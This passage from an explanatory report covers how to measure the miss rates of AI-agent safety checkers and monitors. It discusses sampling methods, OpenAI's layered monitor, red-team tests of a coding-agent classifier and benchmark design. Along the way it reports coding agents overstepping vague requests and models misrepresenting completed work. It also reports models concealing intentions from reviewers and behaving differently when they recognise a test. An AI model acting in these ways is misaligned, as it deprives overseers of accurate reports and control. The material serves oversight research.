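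views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's safety models, and ε is a small positive number. A language model labels the selected items, and the system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. If one item has a hundred times another's chance, it counts for a hundredth as much when it is drawn. This corrects for the oversampling of risky items, so the estimate doesn't depend on the risk score being right, though a poor score mostly makes it less precise.

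The same weights would give recall if the evaluators also recorded whether a checker had flagged each sampled item:

recall ≈ (sum of 1/p over flagged violations) / (sum of 1/p over all violations in the sample)

Here p is an item's chance of selection. Pinterest's own sample couldn't supply this for every kind of enforcement, because it includes only items that somebody viewed that day and so omits anything a checker removed before its first view.

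Without the small number ε, an item with a risk score near zero would have almost no chance of selection, and those items include the violations that the safety models fail to recognise. Pinterest also assigns a typical score to items that don't have one yet, so that new content stays in the sample. Even with ε, the violations that the models miss may not be sampled, and any that is sampled carries a very large weight, like the single violation that would have stood for 950.

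To track the cost of unequal weights, Pinterest reports an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the invented example above, 1,000 ratings have a weight of 45 and 1,000 have a weight of 950, which gives an effective sample of about 1,100 out of 2,000. The formula doesn't account for the benefit of finding more violations, so maximising the effective sample alone would always lead to equal weights. Dobi and colleagues therefore choose the settings expected to find the most violations while keeping the effective sample above a minimum. In their simulations, favouring risky items moderately worked well, but favouring them more strongly made the estimates much worse.

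Weighting also multiplies the raters' false positives. In the first example, an error rate of 0.1% would add two false misses to a clean sample of 2,000. After weighting, those two would count as 995 misses in the full traffic and lower estimated recall to 50%. Positives therefore have to be rechecked before weighting.

OpenAI has a sampling method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify the most useful data for safety evaluations. A logistic classifier can calculate a probability from an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text. This takes very little computing, whereas a reasoning model has to read the whole conversation. The word "Recursively" suggests that the findings of each round guide the search in the next. This method should find more violations per rating than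 random sampling does, but it can support an estimate of recall only if every conversation has some chance of selection and the evaluators know that chance. Otherwise it produces a longer list of incidents with the same bias as any other list of violations that people happened to find.

### Failures too rare for human sampling

If a sample of 2,000 actions contains no violations, the true rate could still be 1,500 per million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people use language models on such a scale that failures nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent in deployment. Researchers have mainly tried to measure lower rates by having models label much larger samples and by making the failure artificially common.

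In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used the first approach at OpenAI. They sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A language model then graded the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. One event in 100,000 is a rate of 0.001%. By the rule of three, the true rate would have to be about 0.003% to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

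That calculation assumes that the grader recognises the event when it occurs. If the grader has recall r, then n clean verdicts limit the true rate only to

3 / (n × r)

If the grader recognises 70% of violations, the limit rises modestly, from 0.003% to about 0.0043%. But r is an average over all kinds of violation, and the formula gives no limit for a kind that the grader never recognises, however large the sample. False alarms are easier to deal with, because people can reread the few replies that the grader marked.

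Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting rates with rates from real ChatGPT traffic, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. The predictions were off by a factor of roughly three on average. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related behaviour, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. A developer therefore shouldn't use rates from public chats to judge how many violations a coding agent's checker is likely to miss. Even close agreement between the two sets of rates wouldn't prove that the grader finds every violation, since a failure it can't recognise could be absent from both.

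The second route changes the model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) addresses the problem that the number of labelled runs needed to measure a failure rate grows in inverse proportion to that rate. In its running example, developers fine-tune the model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens in the same amount of time whatever the tokens are. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose timing can leak information about the secret. The original and fine-tuned models typically produce no failures in 2,000 runs each, so the test can't establish that the fine-tuning helped. Measuring both rates directly takes a few hundred thousand runs.

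Their method pushes the model's word choices backwards, away from the fine-tuned version:

log p(α) = log p(original) + α × [log p(original) − log p(fine-tuned)] − constant

Each p is the probability of the next token, the piece of text a model produces in one step. The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 move the model past the original, in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs.

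Reichherzer and colleagues use those failures to estimate the rare rate in two ways. The first uses token probabilities to calculate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then extends that line back to α = 0 and α = −1. The second weights each failure by how probable it would be under the target model compared with the amplified one, the same principle as Pinterest's weights. ALE came within a factor of three of a direct measurement in 37 of 41 tests. It estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with at most about 1,000 labelled runs.

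The weighting did worse on longer pieces of code, where failures take several forms and the amplified model doesn't always produce all of them. The estimate misses any form that never appears, just as Pinterest's would miss violations that had no chance of being selected. ALE also needs access to both versions of the model. It estimates how often the model fails on chosen prompts, but live traffic is an unknown mixture of prompts, so ALE can't replace a sample of that traffic. A developer could still use it to learn whether a particular failure is common enough to be worth looking for.

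*SCARCE* (2026) estimates how likely a policy violation is at each turn when a given fraction of users is trying to cause one, using the internal activations of the classifier Llama Guard 3. The fraction of hostile users is an input to the calculation, so a developer would still have to estimate it from real traffic.

### The random 5% in OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI already includes a random sample in the monitoring system it described in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit, the first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts the extra false alarms. In the cases they flag, a model-based reviewer reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer also finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the case in more detail and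 can run code to test the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a final stage compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before anyone receives an alert.

The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI added this sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. Since the selection is random, each sampled case represents 20 unflagged cases.

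OpenAI could estimate recall as in this example, which uses invented numbers. The probes flag 50,000 of 1,000,000 sessions, and the reviewer upholds 400 of those flags. The random sample includes 47,500 of the other 950,000 sessions, and the reviewer flags five of them. Since the sample covers one in 20 of those sessions, the probes missed an estimated 100 violations. They therefore appear to have caught 400 of about 500, a recall of 80%.

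This measures the probes against the reviewer, which also makes mistakes. If both miss another 500 violations, the probes' true recall is 400/1,000, or 40%, but the random sample would not show this. The investigating agent can't find those misses because it receives only what the reviewer flagged. It can remove false flags, which is useful when each one counts for 20. To measure the reviewer's misses, OpenAI would need people to rate a random sample of the sessions the reviewer passed, and neither outlet's account mentions one.

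The two layers' errors may be less alike than those of two models reading the same text, because the probes work on internal activations and the reviewer works on the written record. This difference can also distort the comparison. OpenAI says that its advanced models have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. If a model hid its intentions from the reviewer but not from the probes, the reviewer might dismiss a correct flag, and the calculation would count it as a false alarm.

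OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so the 5% sample contains nothing from them. The reviewer can still miss violations in this traffic, and the published design includes no method for estimating how often it does. The sample also excludes sessions that never enter the monitoring system, like the unreviewed Codex traffic that METR and Redwood Research found in the summer.

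Reviewers may not be allowed to read a random sample of customers' sessions. The version of the monitor for external use doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, and it complies with agreements that bar OpenAI from storing a customer's data. For such traffic, the customer may be the only one who can rate the unflagged cases.

### Inferring the total from two detectors

Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of violations, including missed ones, without sampling unflagged cases. Ecologists use it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

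For violations, let n1 and n2 be the numbers that two detectors catch, m the number that both catch, and N the unknown total. If the detectors err independently, the first catches the same share of the second's finds as it does of all violations:

m / n2 = n1 / N

which rearranges to

N = n1 × n2 / m

Anthropic's tester study offers a rare chance to check this formula against a known total, because each of its 1,053 paid testers received one planted dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, and the auto mode classifier blocked 937. The classifier missed six of the commands that the testers rejected, so both caught 137.

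| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The formula gives 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978, which is only 7% below the true total of 1,053. But the formula is needed only to estimate how many commands both people and the classifier missed, because the 943 that at least one of them caught can be counted directly. Subtracting those 943 from 978 gives an estimate of 35 missed commands, while the true number is 110.

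Chance doesn't explain the shortfall. The usual 95% interval around the estimate, about 947 to 1,009, excludes the true total. If people and the classifier had erred independently, we would expect the classifier to miss about 16 of the 143 commands that people caught. It missed six, and with independent errors a count that far from 16 would occur less than 1% of the time.

The classifier blocked 96% of the commands that people noticed (137/143) and 88% of those they missed (800/910), for an overall recall of 89%. An evaluator who knew only about the noticed commands would have estimated the classifier's miss rate at 4%, when it was really 11%. This is the bias in incident logs that the covariance formula described earlier. The covariance is 0.0093 and people noticed 13.6% of the commands, so recall on the noticed commands is higher than overall recall by 0.0093/0.136, or about 7 percentage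 points.

The bias could easily be larger elsewhere. The testers probably missed many dangerous commands because they approved prompts without reading them, since they caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Lapses of attention have little to do with how hard a command is to recognise, so they make people's errors more independent of the classifier's. Two language models that both read every case carefully lack this source of independence.

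Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of three leading models on safety questions. If two models with that correlation each caught 700 of 1,000 violations, about 616 violations would be caught by both. The formula would then estimate a total of 795 violations, which implies that each model has a recall of 88% instead of 70%. It would also imply that both models missed about 11 violations, when the true number is 216.

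When two detectors tend to find the same violations, the estimated total is too low and recall looks too high. OpenAI's report that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported is an extreme case, because m then equals n1 and the formula returns N = n2, as if the monitor had missed nothing. If one detector specialises in data leaks and the other in deletions, they overlap little and the estimated total is too high. False flags also raise the estimate, because they enlarge n1 or n2 without adding much to the overlap, so raters have to confirm both sets of catches before the estimate is calculated.

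Both detectors also need to examine the same cases separately, which seldom happens in a running product without planning. When a classifier blocks a command, the user never gets the chance to reject it, and a person who reviews only what the classifier passed can't find any of the violations it caught. An evaluator can arrange separate checks by running a second checker on all the traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. With a third checker, the evaluator can also estimate how strongly the verdicts of each pair depend on each other, but the calculation needs an assumption about how all three behave together. That assumption can't be tested because the violations that all three miss are not observed.

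A second checker may be more useful for sorting cases than for estimating how many violations were missed. The cases that only the second checker flags form a natural suspicious group, and those that neither flags form the ordinary group. Every command in the tester study was dangerous, so raters who checked a random half of the 116 that the classifier had allowed would have found about 58 violations and estimated the total almost exactly. In live traffic, the violations that both checkers miss are mixed in with hundreds of thousands of harmless actions, so ruling out more than about 50 of them still takes the same 57,000 ratings.

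## What a controlled test scenario must contain

In a controlled test, the evaluator plants the violations and knows how many there are, so nobody has to search unflagged traffic for missed ones. A few hundred planted cases can be enough for a measurement that took 57,000 ratings in the live-traffic example. But the test may not be realistic. Planted violations may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones, and the evaluator decides how common each kind is.

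That second choice can move the result a long way, because overall recall is an average over kinds of violation:

overall recall = sum over kinds of (share of violations × recall on that kind)

Suppose a checker flags 95% of data leaks, 80% of destructive commands and 40% of actions that exceed what the user permitted. On a test with equal numbers of each, its recall is 72%. If violations in live use are 10% leaks, 20% destructive commands and 70% actions that exceed permission, its recall there is 54%. Evaluators can't learn the live mix from the test, so they should report recall for each kind of violation separately and treat any pooled figure as specific to the test's mix.

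### Seven requirements

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A written rule | The labels follow one rule and the checker another |
| Matched cases that differ only in the violation | The checker reacts to a topic or a phrase that happens to accompany the violations |
| Harmless cases that look suspicious | A checker that flags anything alarming gets a good score |
| Kinds of violation drawn from real incidents | The authors plant what they can imagine, which may rarely happen |
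| A frozen checker version | The result averages over several different checkers |
| A held-out set that outsiders keep | The developers tune the checker on the test |
| Enough independent cases of each kind | Chance differences look like real ones |

Auto mode's results in *Ajar* show the effect of the rule. *Ajar*, which builds its tests on the agent-security benchmark AgentDojo, labels a call as excessive if the user's task does not need it, so even a harmless look at an account balance counts. Auto mode's own rules target dangerous or unauthorised actions, not unnecessary ones. By *Ajar*'s stricter standard, auto mode allowed 54% of excessive calls, or 30% when each call is weighted by the harm it could do. Auto mode would have let through 74 of AgentDojo's own 581 attacks, or 13%, and only this figure is close to a miss rate for the job that auto mode does.

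A rule must also specify when a flag counts as a catch, because an agent may write a harmful script several steps before running it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tests automated checkers, asks in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) whether a checker should step in when the agent introduces a risky change or only when it executes or publishes the change. If the rule doesn't specify this, one evaluator may count an early block as a false flag and another as a success.

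Matched cases show whether a checker responds to the violation or to its surroundings. Suppose a checker is tested on 100 pairs, each with a violation and a matching harmless case. It flags both cases in 60 pairs, only the violation in 25, only the harmless case in 5 and neither in 10. Its recall is 85%, but it also flags 65% of the harmless cases. The difference of 20 percentage points measures how well it tells the two apart. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests monitors on 3,010 samples of question answering, code and reasoning that pair misbehaviour with benign behaviour. The 22 language models tested as monitors generally showed a trade-off between misses and false alarms.

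The position of a violation can also give it away. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each complete a step and file a report. A program planted a defect at one of the first five steps, with 96 of the 480 base cases for each position, and every defective case had a matching case without the defect. One of the two agent models blamed the first step for 95% of the missing records it reported. Because the positions were balanced, a system that always blames the first step would score 20%, the same as guessing. If most defects had entered at the first step, that system would have scored well.

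Arslan's results also show why the harmless cases need to include some that look suspicious. A language model acting as auditor read the agents' reports and decided whether there was a defect and who caused it. In 7,996 clean cases where no agent had raised an alarm, it accused nobody. In clean cases where an agent had raised a false alarm, it named an innocent party 34% of the time with one agent model and 63% with the other. If the test had included only clean cases without alarms, the auditor's measured false-positive rate would have been zero.

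Real incidents are a good source of violations, but they include only what somebody noticed. Outsiders can add other kinds by asking what else the agent's access allows it to do. Placing the violation inside real work also helps. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) inserted five kinds of failure, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions, into recorded coding sessions, so everything around the failure came from ordinary use.

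Freezing a checker's version prevents deliberate changes, but a checker built on a language model can still give different verdicts on identical input. *Ajar* reports that any two of its repeated auto mode runs agreed on 95% to 96% of verdicts. An evaluator should run a frozen checker several times on the same cases and report how much the results vary.

People outside the checker's development team need to keep the held-out test set, because developers who learn which cases the checker missed can use those cases to improve it, and the cases are then no longer held out. An outside tester can report rates and general weaknesses and release some examples while keeping the rest. Each round of feedback still makes the set less useful for testing, so a later version of the checker needs new cases.

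### How many cases are enough

For a recall of p and a margin of d on either side, the usual approximation for the number of independent cases is

n ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval. With p = 0.90 and d = 0.05, the required number of planted cases is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. Each kind of violation needs that many, so a test of five kinds needs about 690.

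| Expected recall | Cases for a margin of 5 points | Cases for a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 138 | 384 |
| 95% | 73 | 203 |

The evaluator has to guess recall before measuring it, and guessing too high makes the interval wider than planned. With 138 cases, the margin is about 5 points if recall is 90% but nearly 7 if it is 80%. Planning for a lower recall than the developers expect prevents the wider margin but requires some extra cases. In a study of monitoring prompts, Apollo Research used between 211 and 231 sessions for each kind of failure, enough for a margin of about 4 points at a recall of 90% if every session were a violation. The sessions ranged from mild to severe, so each group had fewer clear violations than sessions.

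The number of harmless cases needs to be set separately from the number of harmful ones. A matched set of 138 harmless twins is large enough to show that a checker flags half of them, but too small to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Even if the checker flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be about 2%. The twins measure how the checker handles difficult harmless cases, but the evaluator also needs thousands of ordinary ones to measure how often it interrupts routine work.

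Test authors often make many cases from one template, and such cases are not independent. If m cases share a template and their results have a correlation of ρ, the formula given earlier for judges becomes

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

An evaluator who writes 14 templates and makes ten versions of each has 140 cases. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, those cases give about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the margin of error at 90% recall grows from 5 percentage points to about 12. In *Ajar*, 10,471 tests came from 97 tasks, and using more than about a quarter of each task's tests barely changed the estimates. *Ajar* therefore calculates its 95% intervals by resampling whole tasks.

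### Varying the request and holding the rest fixed

Making many versions of one case can also help find out what causes a result. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 families of software operations, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For instance, the tasks that destroy data draw on the accidental deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017.

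Within a family, the environment, the tools and the correct safe action stay the same, and only the wording of the request changes. As in AmPermBench, the wording varies in how clearly it states the intended action (four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague hint), how clearly it identifies the target (four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects), and how much damage could result (two levels).

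Each of the 69 families has 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions, for 2,208 prompts in all. A person wrote the clearest version of the request in each family, and fixed substitutions produced the other 31. A program compares the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent performed the intended action, touched a wrong object or did more than the task required.

Five combinations of agent software and model ran the test without an approval step. They overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs, or 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Because everything else was fixed, Ji and colleagues could trace most of the unsafe behavior to how vaguely the request named its target. When the request named a unique target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully safe, compared with 9% when the target was vaguest. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering the share of fully safe runs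 from 51% to 29%, and the level of potential damage made almost no difference (42% against 43%).

UnderSpecBench tests agents and reports no checker verdicts. To adapt its design for a checker, an evaluator would also have to hold the proposed action fixed, because when an agent chooses the action, a vaguer request changes both the action and the wording the checker judges it against. A checker test could save the environment just before the change and write three actions for each family: the safe one, one on a wrong target and one that is too broad. The checker would then judge each action under all 32 wordings. The results would show directly whether its verdict on a deletion depends on the breadth of the request but not on who owns the target. AmPermBench could provide only indirect evidence of this, because its agent chose different actions in different tasks.

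The labels would need some changes before they could be used to test a checker. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete "the old branch", three branches fit, and the agent happens to pick the right one. UnderSpecBench counts this as a success because the benchmark specifies which branch the user meant, but neither the agent nor the checker has that information. The written rule has to specify whether a lucky guess is authorised, and for a destructive action an evaluator could reasonably decide that it isn't. An action labelled safe under every wording when testing the agent may then be a violation under the vaguer wordings when testing the checker.

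Testing three actions in 32 wordings for each of 69 families would produce 6,624 verdicts, but a checker may treat all the wordings of one family alike. The test would then have effectively only 69 independent cases of each kind, and the margin of error at 90% recall would be about 7 points. Giving the actions directly to the checker measures recall only on the cases it examines. If the live product lets some file edits skip the checker, as auto mode does, the evaluator has to run the same actions through the whole product to measure coverage.

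### People still have to check the planted cases

When an author plants a violation in a scenario, other people may not agree that the result breaks the rule. Arslan tested this with a blind sample of 40 cases and set the pass marks before the rater gave any answers. Every label was right, and the rater found no defects beyond those the program had planted. But only 70% of the cases met the standard for being unambiguous, below the pass mark of 90%.

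In all six failures, a required record was missing. The failure rate was 30%, so the question covered 20 cases, presumably the defective ones. The 95% interval for 14 out of 20 is about 48% to 85%, so the small sample doesn't explain the failure. No unplanted defects were found in 40 cases, but that is consistent with a rate of up to 7.5%, so it doesn't show that the rate was within the 5% limit.

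Arslan suspected that the question had mixed up whether the stated fact was clear with whether the defect mattered, and a second review of 20 defective cases assessed the two separately. The stated fact was clear in all 20. Whether the defect mattered was arguable in half of them, all of which were omissions. One rater did both reviews, so we don't know how often a second rater would have agreed.

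Arguable cases can change a planted test's recall as much as disputed cases did in the earlier rating example. Two raters should therefore label the planted cases and their twins, using the blind procedure described earlier, before the checker runs. An evaluator who drops arguable cases only after seeing the verdicts may be tempted to drop the ones the checker missed.

The material around a planted violation also needs checking, because it may contain violations that nobody planted. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and collected 900 review sessions by language models. These were ordinary quality errors, not safety violations, but the method is the same. The main comparison gave each approach two reviews. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, plus one by GPT-5.4 found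 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 22 percentage points. It is less clear that using two different models caused the difference, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could be due to chance.

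The study's scoring is a larger worry. Song acknowledges that nobody independently annotated the planted errors or manually checked the program that matched the reviewers' comments to them. According to Song's records, Claude, one of the reviewers, had also planted the errors. The program credits a comment that cites the right line even if it describes a different problem, which raises recall. It counts a correct comment about an unplanted defect as a false alarm, which lowers precision. It also compares keywords with descriptions in Korean, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run were in English. The language of the reviews could therefore explain some of the 14-point gap, because one of the two pairs compared includes twice as many reviews by Claude as the other.

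An evaluator testing a safety checker can avoid most of these problems by recording exactly which action was planted and whether the checker flagged it. Comments need to be matched to errors only when the checker writes free text. Unplanted violations are still a problem, so people have to read the checker's apparent false flags before calculating precision from a planted test.

### Apollo's test of auto mode

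Apollo Research's pilot test of auto mode met several of the requirements. Over two weeks, Apollo's staff inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The three sets of attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

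Anthropic reports two results, and they differ in what they can support:

| Result | Attacks included | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | Only attacks Anthropic never had | About half of earlier misses caught, about 2% of earlier catches missed |
| Pooled | Held-out attacks and those shared for hardening | Miss rate fell from 12% to 7% |

The pooled figure includes attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier, so it is partly a score on the training material. The held-out result is better evidence that the changes work on new attacks, but it is not a miss rate. If the old miss rate on the held-out set was m, the new one is

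0.5 × m + 0.02 × (1 − m)

An old miss rate of 12% would give a new one of about 7.8%, and 30% would give 16%. If the old rate was below about 4%, the changes would have made the classifier slightly worse. Anthropic did not publish the old rate, so the held-out miss rate is unknown.

Some of the improvement may also be ordinary variation between runs. If auto mode's verdicts on these attacks varied as much as they did in *Ajar*, about 4.5% would differ between two runs of the same version, roughly half in each direction. At a miss rate of 12%, an unchanged classifier would catch nearly a fifth of its earlier misses on a second run and miss about 2.6% of its earlier catches. The 2% loss could therefore be noise. Recovering half the misses is more than this calculation predicts, but the hardening itself probably recovered fewer than half of them. Running the old version twice on the held-out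 set would have measured the variation directly.

Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of attacks, or the false-positive rate before and after the changes. In a small test, chance can easily produce a five-point difference. An evaluator who tested the two versions on separate sets of attacks would need more than 500 in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 7%. Testing both versions on the same attacks would take fewer attacks. The false-positive rate matters because a classifier that blocks more of everything will also catch more attacks.

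Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its models do unprompted. That rate could be higher or lower than 7%, because auto mode's known weakness is in judging whether an action is permitted, rather than in recognizing obvious malice.

Apollo Research plans to repeat such campaigns when developers release new monitor versions or when models become riskier. That schedule suits how quickly checkers change. Anthropic added a similar caution to a different comparison in the same announcement, because OpenAI had updated its automatic reviewer after the test.

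### When the way of testing changes the verdict

To test a violation, the tester has to get the agent to attempt it, and how they do so can determine the measured recall. As described earlier, auto mode allowed every call in *Ajar* when the instruction was in the user's message, so a test built that way would give a recall of zero. If the instruction is in the system prompt, there is no sign that the user wanted the same calls. They then look less authorised than many real violations, so the test may overstate recall.

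The bias probably matters for auto mode because auto mode is weak at judging what the user has permitted. A test needs user messages that almost permit the planted action. Anthropic's study with paid testers used only clearly dangerous commands, so the classifier's 89% recall applies only to clear dangers.

Agents may also decline to attempt the planted action, which removes that case from the test. AgentDojo supplied 609 attacks, and auto mode's results cover 581 of them. Auto mode would have let through 74, or 13% of those tested. If it had blocked all 28 missing attacks, the share would be 12%, and if it had allowed them all, 17%. The range is narrow here because few cases are missing. An evaluator should calculate this range whenever refusals remove cases, because an agent may be most likely to refuse the blatant violations, which are also the easiest to flag.

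The instructions given to the checker also affect the test results. Arslan first told the auditor that a defect had entered the process. In clean cases where every agent had stayed silent, the auditor agreed 62% of the time for one agent model and 83% for the other. With a neutral prompt, it claimed no defects in any of these cases. The leading prompt did not help it find real defects either. For one agent model, the auditor named the right step in 26% of defective cases, compared with 38% with the neutral prompt. Evaluators should therefore test a checker with the exact prompt it uses in live operation, and should not tell it that the session contains a violation.

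Inserting the action into a recorded session avoids having to persuade an agent to take it, and gives every version of the checker identical cases. But the inserted action may look abrupt because the agent's earlier steps were working toward something else, and a checker that reads the whole session may flag that break instead of the violation. Inserting harmless actions at the same points would show whether the checker is flagging the break.

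### When agents behave differently in tests

Letting an agent commit violations on its own avoids that abruptness, but the agent may recognise the test. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work, rather than about the task itself. In December 2026, OpenAI reported that models that metagame heavily respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Most people would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested.

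Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents heed warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised Codex logs. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57% to 84% of test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

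The model's success rate depended heavily on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 23% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the warning for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, models that did better in the test tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

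A checker's recall does not depend directly on how often the agent misbehaves, because recall counts only the violations. A gap between the agent's behavior in the test and in live use matters if it changes the mix of violations, such as the proportion of leaks to deletions. The reason for a violation can matter too. An agent that ignores a genuine warning because it suspects a trick leaves a different record from one that overlooks the warning during a long task. If the checker catches one of these kinds more often than the other, and their proportions differ between the test and live use, its recall will differ as well.

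Signs that a test is artificial can more directly affect monitors that read the agent's reasoning. In a test, that reasoning often mentions that the situation looks artificial, and the monitor may then treat the violation as less serious or flag the remark itself. Evaluators can calculate recall separately for sessions with and without such remarks. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so remarks there can't affect it. A checker built on a language model might also recognise an artificial case from the request or the tool calls. Hsu and Arnesen measured agents, so their results don't show how often checkers do this or whether it raises or lowers recall.

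Using recorded production work can reduce these cues. OpenAI replays anonymised conversations up to a chosen point and has a new model continue from there, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a kind of bad behaviour changed substantially, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. OpenAI considers the replayed conversations much less likely to reveal a test, but it thinks they represent only risks above a certain frequency and that purpose-built tests are better for rare, severe ones.

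Planting rare violations in recorded sessions combines the two, and it works well for testing a checker that judges each action before it runs. OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a session is simulated. No response has to be simulated if the recorded session supplies everything up to the planted action and the test ends with the checker's verdict. Testing a monitor that reads finished sessions also requires a believable continuation after the planted action, and a continuation that seems realistic to current models may look artificial to later ones.

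## What a checker should be compared with

To judge whether a checker is useful, a developer has to compare it with a baseline, meaning whatever would otherwise be in its place. A checker that catches 89% of violations may still not be worth running, because a program that blocked 89% of all actions at random would have the same recall. Even a very accurate checker adds little if the agent it checks almost never commits a violation.

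| Baseline | What the evaluator runs on the same cases | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | The agent alone | Whether to run a checker at all |
| A trivial rule | Flag everything, flag at random, or match a few keywords | Whether a model is worth its cost over a simple program |
| People approving actions as they usually do | Ordinary users working through prompts | Whether to replace the prompts |
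| Careful expert review | Specialists with time, context and tools | Whether the checker can decide high-stakes actions alone |
| A rival checker | Another product, or another version of the same one | Which one to deploy |

The right baseline can differ between users of the same product. Claude Code's auto mode officially replaces approval prompts, but Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. For users in those sessions, auto mode should be compared with having no checker.

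Trivial rules take little effort to test and can change how good a result looks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort 120 software tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting data. The model agreed with human raters on the main action for 90% of the tools. Matching keywords in the tools' names and descriptions reached 78%, so the model improved on this simple rule by about 12 percentage points.

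### Having no checker

A simple calculation shows when a checker is better than nothing. Let a false flag cost one unit and a missed violation cost λ units. Each catch saves λ and each false flag costs one, so running the checker pays when

λ > false flags per catch = (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)) / (recall × base rate)

The hypothetical checker from the first section raised 500 false flags for 80 catches in live use, or about six per catch. It is worth running if a violation does more than about six times as much damage as a wrongly stopped action. Deleting a production database easily meets that condition, but writing an untidy commit message may not.

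Leaving out the baseline of having no checker can produce odd recommendations. Hu's *Safety-Flag* compares language models as content moderators and charts which general-purpose model has the lowest loss at different base rates and values of λ. When 1% of the content is harmful, OLMo-2-7B ranks first at every λ in the chart, up to 10. OLMo flags 9.8% of harmless items and catches 46% of harmful ones, which at that base rate means 21 false flags per catch. Having no moderator would therefore give a lower loss, as it would in all five combinations of base rate and λ where OLMo ranks first.

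The no-checker baseline also shows how many violations there were to prevent. The 720 failed prompt injections against auto mode mentioned earlier came from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company that Anthropic commissioned. Anthropic had not seen the attacks, which had aims such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. The attacks targeted Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

With auto mode off and no additional safeguards, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, that is two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had only about two attacks to stop. Even with a checker that never flagged anything, all 720 attempts on a model would have failed about half the time, so the result is encouraging about the models but provides very little evidence about the checker.

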